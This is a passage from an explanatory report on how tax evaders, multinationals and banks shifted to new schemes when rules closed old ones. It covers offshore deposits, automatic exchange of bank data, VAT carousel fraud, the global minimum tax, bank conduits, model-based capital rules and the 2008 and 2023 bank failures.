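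A treaty between a country and a haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11%. Some of those deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to move their money because of a treaty. If tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, they withdrew about 22% of their money. But each treaty a country signed also raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven with which it still had no treaty, with no increase in havens that already had one.

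A rough calculation suggests that nearly all the money that leaves Switzerland after a treaty could go to other havens. Suppose French residents have $100 million offshore, with $10 million in Switzerland and the rest in havens that have no treaty with France. A treaty with Switzerland removes 11% of the $10 million, or $1.1 million, and the other havens gain 1.2% of their $90 million, or $1.08 million.

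Consistent with this, total deposits in the havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%.

The havens also gamed the G20's rule by signing nearly a third of their 2009 treaties with other havens. These treaties counted toward the twelve the rule required but did not help France or Germany. Even the useful treaties were weak, because a tax authority had to name the person it suspected before it could ask for information. The United States made 894 such requests in five years under all its tax treaties, although one Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

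The figures cover only bank deposits, which made up about a quarter of foreigners' funds in Switzerland. They also count an account as Panamanian if a Panamanian shell company holds it, even if the company's owner lives in Paris. Some evaders may have left their money where it was and started paying tax on it, though Johannesen and Zucman found no sign of this in Swiss data.

### Automatic exchange of bank data

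They concluded that a single agreement covering many countries would work better than one treaty at a time. Governments had already begun to build one. In September 2013 the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, under which banks identify their foreign customers and report their balances and income every year, without waiting for a request. Most countries began sending data in 2017 or 2018 under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, and more than 100 now take part, though the United States runs a separate system.

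Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, studied the effect in Denmark, where they could match reports from foreign banks to people's tax returns, wealth and international bank transfers. Money that people brought home before the reports began was hard to find because it never appears in them, so the researchers looked at transfers into Denmark from tax havens. The end of bank secrecy should affect only transfers from the recipient's own account, not those from somebody else's, such as a foreign employer paying wages.

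Transfers from people's own accounts moved in parallel with the other transfers from 2005 to 2012, then began to rise relative to them in 2013, four years before the first exchange of data. The relative increase eventually reached 150%, and nearly all of it came from the richest 1% of Danes. When the money arrived, the recipients' reported wealth rose by the same amount, so the authority hadn't known about the money. Transfers from countries that aren't tax havens showed no such change.

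Boas and colleagues then estimated what happened to all the wealth that would have stayed hidden without automatic exchange.

| Outcome | Share of the wealth |
|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | about 40% |
| Owners left it abroad but declared it | about 20% |
| Owners didn't declare it, but the authority can now see it | about 10% |
| Still escapes the authority | about 30% |

They add the first three rows and conclude that the offshore tax gap fell by about 70%. The third row counts tax that the state collects only if it audits the owners. Without those audits, the fall is about 60%. Either reduction is far larger than the 2009 treaties produced.

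Foreign banks are partly responsible for the 30% that still escapes. When Danes moved money to or from an account they owned abroad, the foreign bank should have reported the account to Denmark, but in nearly 30% of cases Denmark received no report.

The worldwide estimates depend heavily on the Danish result. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimates in *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) that the untaxed share of offshore financial wealth fell from at least 90% to 27%. The 27% figure assumes that 30% of accounts go unreported everywhere, as in Denmark, and that owners evade tax on 90% of the money in them. Other assumptions give estimates from 15% to 37%. *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, warns that poorer countries may benefit less because they have less capacity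 to process the reports.

In *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, Boas, Collin and colleagues compared the data that countries received with independent estimates of offshore wealth. In the countries with the most detailed figures, the reports covered between 38% and 93% of that wealth, so at the low end most of it was still unreported.

### From bank accounts to property

Automatic exchange covers financial assets but not real estate, so a tax evader can sell the shares in his Swiss account and buy a house. Alstadsæter and colleagues cite research by Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry, who found that buyers from tax havens bought more property in England and Wales after the new standard was introduced. A rough calculation suggests that about a quarter of the financial wealth that left the havens went into real estate.

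A leak of property records from Dubai suggests that many of the buyers don't declare their houses, though some surely do. The leak included 227 tax residents of Norway, who had to declare their foreign property under the country's wealth tax, but only 66 of them had done so.

If a quarter is about right, displacement was much smaller than in 2009, when nearly all the money that moved seems to have gone to another haven. A house is a poor substitute for a bank account because it takes months to sell and the owner can't spend part of it. Fleischer had this kind of constraint in mind. Crypto-assets are easier to sell, and Parrinello's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* lists them with real estate as gaps in the standard. Countries have agreed to start exchanging data on crypto-assets in 2027.

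### VAT fraud, one product at a time

Governments tried to stop *missing-trader fraud* by changing the rules for one product after another, which makes the displacement unusually easy to follow. The fraud is plain evasion, and a typical British case in the mid-2000s worked like this:

1. A British trader bought £1 million of mobile phones from another EU country. Sales between businesses in different EU countries carried no VAT, so it paid none to the seller.
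2. It sold the phones to another British company for £1 million plus £175,000 of VAT. It should have passed the VAT on to HMRC, but it disappeared with the money.
3. The buyer, or another company further down the chain, exported the phones and claimed a refund of the £175,000 from HMRC.

HMRC had now paid out £175,000 it never received. The fraudsters could then import the same phones and start again, which is why people also call this carousel fraud.

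In June 2007 Britain introduced a *reverse charge* for phones and computer chips, under which the business buying the goods accounts for the VAT instead of the seller. On a £1 million sale, the seller receives no VAT, so it has none to steal and HMRC doesn't have to catch it. The buyer records £175,000 of VAT due and, if it plans to resell the goods, usually deducts the same amount on the same return.

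Fraudsters moved on to carbon permits, which European companies buy to cover their emissions. Permits suited them even better than phones because a trader could send permits abroad in seconds. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in late 2009 that the fraud had cost governments about €5 billion in 18 months and accounted for up to 90% of permit trading in some countries. France exempted permits from VAT in June 2009, and Britain cut the rate to zero a few weeks later. Trading on the Paris exchange collapsed. Honest companies still needed permits, so the collapse is rough evidence that much of the earlier trading was fraudulent.

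Similar frauds then appeared in wholesale gas, electricity and telephone services, and Britain extended the reverse charge to them too. Its total losses from missing traders fell, which contributed to the long decline in its VAT gap. But nobody can say what share of the fraud moved to other products or countries. The figures for phones and permits cover different places and years, and some gangs would probably have discovered permits anyway.

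A reverse charge on everything would stop fraud from moving between products, but it would let dishonest retailers steal much more. Businesses normally pay VAT in stages, so a retailer who cheats can steal only the tax on his own markup. If businesses charged each other no VAT, the retailer would owe all of it, and the state would lose all of it whenever he cheated. The EU has instead decided to require businesses to report cross-border invoices almost immediately from 2030, which should give authorities a chance to find the missing trader before anyone claims the refund.

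### The crackdown on American corporate shelters

The evidence on companies is weaker because nobody has run an experiment on them. Brock, Schnee and Stinson (2017), in *The Corporate Response to Government Attacks on Tax Shelters*, examined four federal actions against corporate shelters. They couldn't observe shelters directly, so they estimated how likely each company was to use one, based on traits that shelter users tended to share, such as a large gap between the profit reported to shareholders and the profit reported to the IRS.

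After the first actions in the early 2000s, these gaps narrowed and the estimated likelihood of sheltering gradually declined, for both multinationals and companies that operated only in the United States. Later actions had no such effect. Brock and colleagues think this was partly because the earlier ones had already worked and partly because the economy was weakening and companies that expect a loss have less use for a tax shelter.

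This fits the case histories, in which the authorities had put the big accounting firms on the defensive by 2005. But the Enron scandal and a strict new law on company accounts also came in the early 2000s. They gave companies good reason to report more cautious profits to shareholders, which would narrow the gap between those profits and the ones on their tax returns even if the returns didn't change. Another of the traits was using one of the largest audit firms, so a company that left its big auditor and bought the same shelter from a small law firm would have looked less like a shelter user.

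The likelihood score also can't be converted into dollars, so the study doesn't estimate how much tax the crackdown saved or how much of the gaming moved elsewhere. Any gaming that moved most likely went abroad.

### Profit shifting since 2015

A multinational might shift profits by having its French subsidiary pay a subsidiary in Bermuda to use the company's logo, which lowers its profit in France and raises it in Bermuda. In 2015 the OECD launched reforms against this, including reports in which large multinationals tell tax authorities their profit in each country.

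Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that multinationals still shifted $1 trillion to tax havens in 2022, or 35% of the profits they made outside their home countries. This cost governments nearly 10% of their corporate tax revenue. Both shares had hardly changed since 2015, despite the OECD's reforms against profit shifting and a 2017 American tax law that was also meant to discourage it. The estimates are based on the profits that subsidiaries in havens report beyond what their real activity there can explain.

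The losses had grown for decades before they leveled off, so the reforms may have kept them from growing further. Alstadsæter and colleagues acknowledge that profit shifting might have been higher without the reforms. Nobody can be sure, because the reforms applied to nearly all large multinationals at once and left few similar companies for comparison.

Some avoidance certainly shifted to other arrangements. Ireland closed the double Irish to new users in 2015 and gave existing users until the end of 2020. Some companies then moved their patents and trademarks from the Caribbean to Ireland, where they could deduct the acquisition cost from their Irish profits for years.

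### A minimum tax with exceptions

In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large corporate groups, which can be enforced without identifying how a group avoided tax. If a group pays less than 15% on its profits in one country, another country can collect the difference. For example, a group that makes €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5% owes a *top-up tax* of €10 million. The haven can collect this itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. Shifting profits to a zero-tax island therefore saves much less, whichever contract or loan the company uses.

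The minimum tax has large exceptions. A group can exclude an amount of profit based on its staff and equipment in the country. If the group in the example can exclude €40 million, it owes a top-up of only €6 million. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimated that a 15% minimum without loopholes would have raised about 9% of global corporate tax revenue, while the actual version would raise less than 5%. The exclusion also gives companies a reason to move real factories and jobs to low-tax countries, which is a more expensive way to avoid tax.

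The largest exception is for American companies, which account for about 40% of all profit shifting. The United States never adopted the minimum tax and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied it to American groups. Under an arrangement the OECD announced in January 2026, other countries no longer collect top-up taxes from American-owned groups on profits those groups make in the United States or in third countries. A country can still charge its own top-up tax on profits that an American group books there, as Ireland does.

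The justification is that the United States has its own minimum taxes. But its tax on foreign profits is based on a company's average tax rate across all foreign countries. If an American company makes $100 million in a country that taxes it at 25% and $100 million in one that doesn't tax it, its average rate is 12.5%, and it owes the United States little additional tax. A French company in the same position would owe a top-up tax of $15 million on its untaxed profits, before any exclusion.

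The EU, Britain and several other countries began applying the minimum tax in 2024, but large groups didn't have to file their first full returns until mid-2026, so there is still little evidence on how much profit they have stopped shifting. The clearest result so far is that some havens have started taxing large groups. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15% in 2025, since other countries could otherwise have collected the money.

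### Independent data and broad rules

Closures worked best when the authority got its data from someone with little to gain by lying, such as a Danish employer, or when it changed the payoff for a whole class of schemes. The passive-loss rule of 1986, for example, covered almost any tax loss an inactive investor could buy. The reverse charge also changed the payoff, but only for listed products, so fraudsters looked for unlisted ones.

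These are only a handful of cases, and some fit badly. The 2009 treaties gave authorities access to bank data but achieved little, because an authority had to know whom to ask about. The first American crackdown on corporate tax shelters is a more awkward exception. It relied largely on penalties and on disclosure by companies and promoters, who all profited from the shelters, yet sheltering seems to have declined. Perhaps threats worked because the most important promoters were a few famous firms that a criminal conviction could have ruined. The British promoters who close one umbrella company and open another have much less to lose.

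The third party's independence also matters. Parrinello points out that some of the financial institutions that must report under the common standard have only a few owners. If a tax evader owns the institution that holds his money, he is reporting on himself, and the Danish experiment found much more evasion in self-reported income than in income reported by third parties. Employers can also collude with workers by paying part of their wages in cash.

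Ordinary foreign banks fall in between. They don't usually share in the tax a customer saves, but they may lose the customer if they report the account. Denmark can't audit a bank in Singapore, and Singapore's regulator, which could, would collect no extra tax. Boas and colleagues cite an OECD review in which 36% of 101 jurisdictions fell at least partly short of the standard. They estimate that evasion is roughly ten times as common on foreign accounts that banks should report as on income that third parties report within Denmark. The bank reports they use end in 2019, so they can't show whether evaders have since found better hiding places.

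Independent data are most useful against evasion, which depends on hiding facts. They help less against avoidance, where the authority may know exactly what the company did but have no legal right to the tax. Tax authorities have received country-by-country reports on multinationals' profits for years, yet the profits are still in the havens. A broad change in the payoff can also work against avoidance, but it threatens many companies at once, which gives them a shared reason to lobby against it. Congress kept the passive-loss rule, but governments agreed to most of the exceptions to the minimum tax before the first companies paid it.

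## Bank capital rules before and after 2008

The global minimum tax sets a floor on what a large company pays, however it arranges its affairs. Bank regulators have set a similar floor since the 1980s by requiring a bank's shareholders to put up at least a certain share of the money it lends. By 2007 many large banks had found a way to hold hundreds of billions of dollars of assets with almost no shareholder money behind them.

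### What capital is for

Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans, using $92 borrowed from depositors and others and $8 from its shareholders. The $8 is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the shareholders lose $5 and everyone else gets their money back. If borrowers fail to repay $10, the capital is gone and the bank is $2 short of what it owes.

Shareholders often prefer a bank to have less capital. If its loans earn $1 a year after all costs, the return is 12.5% on $8 of capital but 25% on $4. The extra risk falls mostly on the bank's lenders or on the government that insures its deposits. A capital rule therefore costs the owners money and mainly benefits other people, much like a tax.

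The Basel accord of 1988, an agreement among regulators in the main rich economies, set the minimum at 8% of *risk-weighted* assets:

capital required = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

A loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so $100 of these loans needed $8 of capital. Most home mortgages had a weight of 50%, so $100 of them needed $4. The debt of rich countries' governments had a weight of zero. European banks could still hold Greek government bonds without any capital against them shortly before private investors lost more than half their money on the bonds in 2012. A bank could reduce its requirement by taking less risk, as the regulators intended, or by looking for assets that were riskier than their weights implied.

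### Deposit-rate caps and money market funds

An older American rule shows how long a workaround can last. From 1933, federal law capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, and in the 1970s market interest rates rose above the caps. Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) describes how savers turned to money market funds, which pool customers' money, buy safe short-term debt and allow withdrawals at any time, usually at exactly $1 a share. The first fund opened in 1972, and there were 90 by 1980 and 649 by 1990.

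Banks complained that they couldn't compete with the funds. In 1980 Congress decided to phase out the caps rather than extend them to the funds. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), wanted the funds to hold reserves as banks did, but Congress rejected that too. The funds continued to operate after the caps ended.

Savers gained from this, and few economists want the caps back. But the funds were vulnerable to runs, which deposit insurance and capital were supposed to prevent at banks. Suppose a fund has 100 shares at $1 each and its investments fall to $99. If customers with half the shares withdraw at the full price, they take $50 and leave $49 for the rest, or 98 cents a share, so everyone wants to withdraw first. A textbook described this kind of run in 1978. A year earlier, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the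 funds, had tried to limit the accounting that supported the fixed price, but gave way after the industry resisted.

The workaround had looked almost harmless for 36 years when the first large run came in September 2008. The oldest of the funds, the Reserve Primary Fund, lost money on debt issued by the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and investors pulled more than $400 billion out of funds that held anything riskier than government debt.

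In 2010 the SEC tightened the rules on what money market funds could buy. Its 2014 reform made things worse by letting funds charge fees or suspend withdrawals during a run, so in March 2020 investors rushed to withdraw before a fund could lock them in. The SEC largely removed those provisions in 2023. Much of the money has moved to funds that hold only government debt, which are considerably safer.

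### How a conduit worked

By 2007 money market funds were among the main buyers of a product that banks had developed to get around a different rule. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain how it worked. A *conduit* is a separate company that a bank sets up to hold loans or securities. Suppose a bank wants to keep the profit on $100 of company loans without the $8 of capital:

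1. The conduit buys the loans for $100.
2. To pay for them, it sells *asset-backed commercial paper*, which are IOUs that typically fall due within 30 days.
3. The loans last for three to five years, so the conduit must keep selling new paper to repay the old.
4. The bank promises to buy the maturing paper at full price if the conduit can't find new buyers.

Cautious investors wouldn't have bought the paper without the bank's promise, and the amount of capital the bank needed depended on how it worded that promise. Under a *credit guarantee*, the bank paid even if the loans were in default, so regulators treated the guarantee like owning the loans. Under a *liquidity guarantee*, the bank paid only if the loans were not in default. Regulators assumed this covered a temporary shortage of buyers, so they required little or no capital.

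Banks then defined default so that it almost always came too late to affect investors. The definition might depend on the share of borrowers behind on their payments, which rises slowly over months, while the paper fell due in days or weeks. Investors who saw trouble coming could stop buying new paper and collect from the bank before the loans officially defaulted.

| Where the $100 of loans is | Capital required | Who bears most of the loss |
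|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | $8 | The bank |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | $8 | The bank |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before 2004 | $0 | The bank |
| The same, under the US rule of July 2004 | $0.80 | The bank |

If the loans lost a tenth of their value, the investors would get their $100, and the bank would get loans worth $90. The bank would lose $10 and, under the American rule, have only 80 cents of capital set aside for the loss.

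The United States also had a leverage test, which compared a bank's capital with its total assets and ignored risk weights. The test excluded conduits only if they stayed off the bank's balance sheet. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debt in similar vehicles, the board that writes American accounting rules decided that banks should bring their conduits back onto their books. Its rule made an exception for a bank that sold the conduit's *expected loss* to someone else. Defaults had been rare, so the expected loss was tiny. Banks sold notes that covered the first losses, up to about 0.1% of the assets, and kept the rest of the risk.

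The market stopped growing for about three years while banks waited to see what the authorities would do. In July 2004 the US bank regulators permanently allowed banks to leave conduits' assets out of their risk-weighted assets and set the capital charge for liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the normal rate. Growth resumed that autumn.

Regulators had the power to close this scheme, but they examined it and let it continue. They may have believed the guarantees carried little credit risk, or they may have given in to the industry. Closing it would not have been technically difficult. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for loans in a conduit as for loans on the balance sheet, and their banks didn't sponsor any conduits.

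### Who used conduits and who bore the losses

Asset-backed commercial paper outstanding in the US market grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it was larger than the market for US Treasury bills. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, sponsored about three-quarters of it. Citigroup's conduits had $93 billion of paper outstanding, slightly more than the bank's entire capital. The conduits of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had paper outstanding worth more than twice that bank's capital.

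Acharya and colleagues also checked whether banks short of capital used conduits more, using data on 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to total assets had clearly more conduit paper under liquidity guarantees. They did not have more under credit guarantees, which protected investors nearly as well but saved no capital. This difference is good evidence that saving capital was a motive.

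The relationship was much weaker for the regulators' own risk-weighted capital ratio, as one would expect if banks were using conduits to keep that ratio up. Regulators watching only the official ratio would have had trouble telling which banks were short of capital.

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Investors stopped renewing the conduits' paper, and by December only $833 billion was outstanding.

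Hardly any of those investors lost money. By the end of 2008, no paper under a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted, and 97.5% of all the paper had been repaid or was still in good order. The assets' true loss rate is unknown, but assuming they lost 5% to 15% of their value, Acharya and colleagues estimate that sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and investors between $2 billion and $5 billion.

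Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, was the first bank to need a bailout. It had $1.3 billion of capital and $12.5 billion of conduit paper, so a loss of about 10% on that paper would have wiped out its capital.

The banks earned very little for taking this risk. Acharya and colleagues estimate that conduits earned about 10 cents a year on each $100 of assets, and that holding full capital would have cost about 40 cents. If regulators had required full capital, the business would have lost money from the start. At 10 cents a year, a bank would need about 50 years of profits to cover a loss of $5 on each $100.

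### Banks that grade their own risk

Under the Basel II rules, which European banks began using in 2007, a bank could ask to replace the fixed risk weights with its own estimates of how likely its borrowers were to default. Lower estimates reduced the capital it had to hold. Regulators had to approve the models, but banks were still reporting their own risk, much as the Danish taxpayers in the audit experiment had reported their own income and often understated it.

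In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual loans in Germany to study the change to model-based regulation. They found that banks systematically understated risk, and did so more where they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. If 2% of borrowers default, an estimate that is one percentage point too low misses half the defaults.

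Bad forecasts alone could produce such a gap, since the models came into use just before a deep recession. Comparing banks' estimates for the same loans rules out some innocent explanations. When several banks lend to a company together, each reports its own estimate of the risk to its regulator. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than others in the same lending group. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. The weaker banks' estimates also explained borrowers' interest rates less well, so those banks probably hadn't found reassuring information that the others had missed.

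For trading, banks report a *value at risk*, a loss that they expect to exceed on only one day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should exceed its limit about 0.6 times a quarter. World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) gives the actual averages:

| Period | Breaches per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–06 | 0.08 |
| 2007–09 | 1.64 |
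| 2010–12 | 0.18 |

Before the crisis, banks on average breached their stated limits far less often than expected, so the limits were too cautious for the calm markets of the time. When markets turned, the limits proved much too low. These figures look like the result of a shared mistake about how bad things could get, since constant cheating would not have produced them.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's capital fell, it had substantially more breaches of its self-reported risk levels in the following quarter. They found evidence that the incentive to understate risk was at least partly responsible, using a threshold in the Basel rules that changes how much a bank gains by doing so. The effect was largest during periods of stress across the financial system, when regulators most needed reliable reports.

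### How much of 2008 was gaming?

The crisis began in the conduits, so the case for blaming rule-gaming starts with them. They held assets that the capital rules would otherwise have made unprofitable, and financed them with money that lenders could withdraw overnight. Some of the first banks to need rescue had used conduits heavily. Still, it isn't clear how much weight to give the capital rules. Acharya and colleagues called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for conduits in an earlier draft, but "an important motive" in the published version.

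Conduit losses were also only a small part of banks' total losses. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2010 that banks worldwide would write off about $2.2 trillion for 2007–10. Even the high estimate of conduit losses, $204 billion, is about 9% of that. If the 30 largest sponsors had held full capital against their conduits, they would have needed another $69 billion of capital, or 6% more than they had. The extra capital wouldn't have saved the system, although a full capital charge might have stopped banks from setting up most of the conduits.

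The insurance company AIG is another case where gaming was present but did not cause most of the damage. At the end of 2007, it had sold protection on about $380 billion of assets to banks, mostly European, that wanted to reduce their capital requirements. But the losses that brought AIG down came mainly from a much smaller portfolio tied to American mortgages.

Many people in the industry misjudged the housing market. The economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied the home purchases of mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities. Managers who knew a crash was coming should have sold their houses or at least avoided buying bigger ones, but these managers did no better than lawyers or other financial analysts. This suggests that they weren't deliberately passing off bad risks, since people who do that don't usually take the same risks with their own homes.

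Supervisors also failed to use the powers they had. The mortgage lender IndyMac needed more capital to keep its "well capitalized" status for the first quarter of 2008. In May, its regulator let it backdate to March an $18 million payment from its parent company. The bank failed in July. IndyMac gamed the rule without outwitting its regulator, because one of the regulator's own officials approved the backdating.

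Congress wrote some of the weakest rules. It required the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to hold only 45 cents of capital for each $100 of mortgages they guaranteed, and in 2000 it passed a law that kept regulators from overseeing most private derivatives contracts. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, divided over how much such decisions mattered. Its Democratic majority concluded in 2011 that the crisis was avoidable and gave much of the blame to deregulation and weak supervision. Three of the four Republicans objected that European countries with different rules had also had housing bubbles and bank failures. The fourth blamed US housing policy.

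The European evidence is a serious problem for any explanation based only on American deregulation, but less of one for an explanation based on rule-gaming, because European banks also ran conduits, and several of the largest held American mortgages.

Gaming and error also made each other more damaging. A bank with $8 of capital can survive a $5 loss on loans it wrongly thought were safe, but a bank with $0.80 can't. Most of the losses in 2008 probably came from misjudging house prices, but gaming and lenient rules had removed much of the capital that was supposed to absorb such losses.

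### Why the losses came at once

Losses spread among banks in a way that they don't among taxpayers, partly because banks must hold capital in proportion to their assets. If a bank with $100 of assets and $8 of capital loses $2, it has $98 of assets and $6 of capital left. At a required ratio of 8%, $6 of capital supports only $75 of assets, so the bank must raise new capital or sell $23 of assets. If many banks sell the same kind of asset at once, its price falls, and they all lose more.

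If a bank holds half as much capital, the same loss wipes out twice the share of it. A bank with $100 of assets and $4 of capital that loses $2 has to sell about $48 of assets to get back to a capital ratio of 4%.

Conduits also kept loans out of a bank's reported capital ratio. A bank with $8 of capital, $100 of loans on its books and another $100 in a conduit reports a ratio of 8%. When the conduit's investors withdraw, the bank has to take back the other $100, and its ratio drops to 4% before any borrower has defaulted. This happened to many banks in the same weeks because money market funds were deciding whether to renew the commercial paper of all their conduits.

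Gaming is also particularly likely to produce correlated losses, because banks in most countries faced similar rules. They were all attracted to the same risks, those for which the rules required too little capital. Conduits, for example, held highly rated assets that would lose money only in a severe downturn. Each bank's portfolio was diversified but resembled the other banks' portfolios. Taxpayers can copy one another's schemes too, but the costs don't usually all come due at the same time.

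The financial crisis cost far more than anything in the tax cases. US output fell by about 4%, and unemployment reached 10%. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that estimates of lost American output ranged from several trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion. Even a $5 trillion loss would equal the cost of 500 years of corporate tax shelters at Bankman's estimate of $10 billion a year. This comparison understates the difference in harm, because a tax shelter mostly moves money from the state to the taxpayer, while no one receives the lost output.

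Public support was very large, though much of it was loans and guarantees. The US Congress authorized $700 billion for its main rescue program, and the Treasury paid out about $440 billion and got most of it back. According to the National Audit Office, support in Britain peaked at about £1.16 trillion, of which £133 billion was cash. Ireland put €64 billion into its banks, more than a third of a year's GDP, and then needed an international rescue itself. So the claim that there was no ruinous failure was false for some countries, at least if needing outside money to keep the state running counts as ruin.

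### More capital and a cruder test

Regulators responded by requiring banks to hold much more capital, and capital of better quality. They added capital surcharges for the largest banks and yearly *stress tests*, in which the Fed estimates how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. By the Fed's figures, the core capital of the large American banks it tests rose from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12% by 2017, and it has stayed near that level since. Powell (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, said as Fed chair that these reforms had made the banking system substantially more resilient.

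The ratio depends on risk weights, which banks have gamed before, so the new international rules added a *leverage ratio*, which is capital divided by total exposures, regardless of their risk. The minimum is 3%, and the United States set higher levels for its largest banks.

Figures in Acharya and colleagues' study show why such a test could be useful. At the start of 2007, Deutsche Bank and Bank of America had almost the same official capital ratios, 8.5% and 8.6%. But Deutsche Bank's capital was only 1.5% of its total assets, against 6.2% for Bank of America. European accounting rules explain part of the difference, because they make derivatives look larger. Still, an investor who looked only at the official ratio would have thought the banks were equally safe.

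A leverage ratio is harder to game with risk estimates, but it requires as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a loan to a struggling company. A bank close to the limit therefore has a reason to sell the bond and keep the loan. Regulators use both a leverage ratio and risk-weighted requirements because each discourages gaming that the other allows. The American leverage ratio before 2008 shows that even a crude measure can fail if banks can move assets off the balance sheet. The newer version counts many off-balance-sheet commitments.

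### Smaller on the last day of the quarter

Banks can also pass a test by changing what they hold on the day of the test. Lehman Brothers used transactions called Repo 105 to move about $50 billion of securities off its balance sheet at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008, and took them back days later. It was in effect borrowing against the securities but booked the deals as sales.

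The leverage ratio gave banks a new reason to do something similar, usually without misleading accounts. Many foreign banks had to report their ratio as of the last day of each quarter. The economist Benjamin Munyan found that these banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one part of the US market for short-term secured loans at quarter-end and returned soon afterward. American banks had less reason to do this because their leverage rule used daily averages for most assets.

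The surcharge for the largest American banks was easier to influence, since the Fed calculated much of it from year-end figures. Regulators knew this and proposed using averages over the year instead, in 2023 and again in March 2026. The surcharge rule dates from 2015, so the problem has lasted more than ten years. The fix is simple and hardly anyone opposes it in principle, but the larger political fight over capital has delayed it.

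### Lending outside the banks

Displacement is harder to measure. Non-bank companies now make most new American home mortgages, and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, held well over $1.5 trillion worldwide by 2025. The economist Greg Buchak and colleagues, whom Partnoy cites, estimate that regulation accounts for about 60% of the growth in non-bank mortgage lending from 2007 to 2015, so capital rules probably contributed a lot. But non-banks also had better technology, and private credit funds can often decide faster than a bank.

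Whether this is dangerous depends on who bears the losses. Suppose a bank lends $100 to a mid-sized company. At a weight of 100% it needs $8 of capital. If a private credit fund makes the loan with $40 from its investors and $60 borrowed from the bank, the bank's loan may qualify for a weight of 20%. The bank then needs only 96 cents:

8% × 20% × $60 = $0.96

This looks like the conduit again, except that the fund's investors lose the first $40, so most of the risk really has moved. They have also usually agreed to leave their money in for years, so they can't run as the buyers of commercial paper did. Funds aimed at ordinary savers deserve more suspicion because they offer easier withdrawals.

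American banks had lent more than $1 trillion to non-bank financial companies by 2025, so a bad enough downturn would still cause them losses. The banks also rely on these companies to check the final borrowers. The car lender Tricolor failed in September 2025 amid accusations that it had pledged the same loans to several lenders, and JPMorgan Chase lost $170 million. JPMorgan can easily afford that, but the case illustrates how much less outsiders know about loans made by non-banks than about those on banks' own books.

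### The 2018 law and the failures of 2023

Congress loosened some of the post-crisis rules in 2018. It raised the asset threshold for automatically applying the stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Fed decide which of them to apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. The Fed relaxed many of its own requirements in 2019.

Silicon Valley Bank, which had lobbied for a higher threshold, grew to $209 billion in assets. It put much of its customers' money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year it reported core capital of about 12% of risk-weighted assets. That figure excluded about $15 billion of losses on bonds the bank had classified as "held to maturity", nearly as much as its total equity of about $16 billion. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators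 closed the bank the next day.

Signature Bank failed the same weekend and First Republic seven weeks later. Together, the three banks had more than $500 billion of assets. In Switzerland, Credit Suisse needed a state-backed takeover even though it had reported core capital of 14%.

The 2018 law doesn't fully explain Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Stricter rules would have forced the bank to count losses on another, smaller group of bonds, but not the $15 billion. Its supervisors had noticed serious problems but were slow to act. The Fed's own review blamed the bank's managers, its supervisors and the looser rules. A later outside review found that the division of authority between the Fed's board and its regional banks had weakened supervision, according to the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times, 2026).

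It is debatable whether the bank was gaming the rules. Accounting standards allow a bank to ignore price changes on bonds it intends to keep, which is reasonable as long as it can keep them. The bank seems to have believed its own figures. As in 2008, the official capital ratio stayed healthy until depositors asked for their money.

### Capital rules in December 2026

In July 2023, US regulators proposed raising capital requirements for the largest banks by up to 19%. Banks fought the proposal with lobbying and television advertisements, and it never took effect. *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (Roland, 2026) reports that the replacement proposed in March 2026 would instead lower requirements by 4.8%, including the effect of related changes to the stress tests. The Fed's board is due to vote on the final rules on December 10, according to *The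 Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

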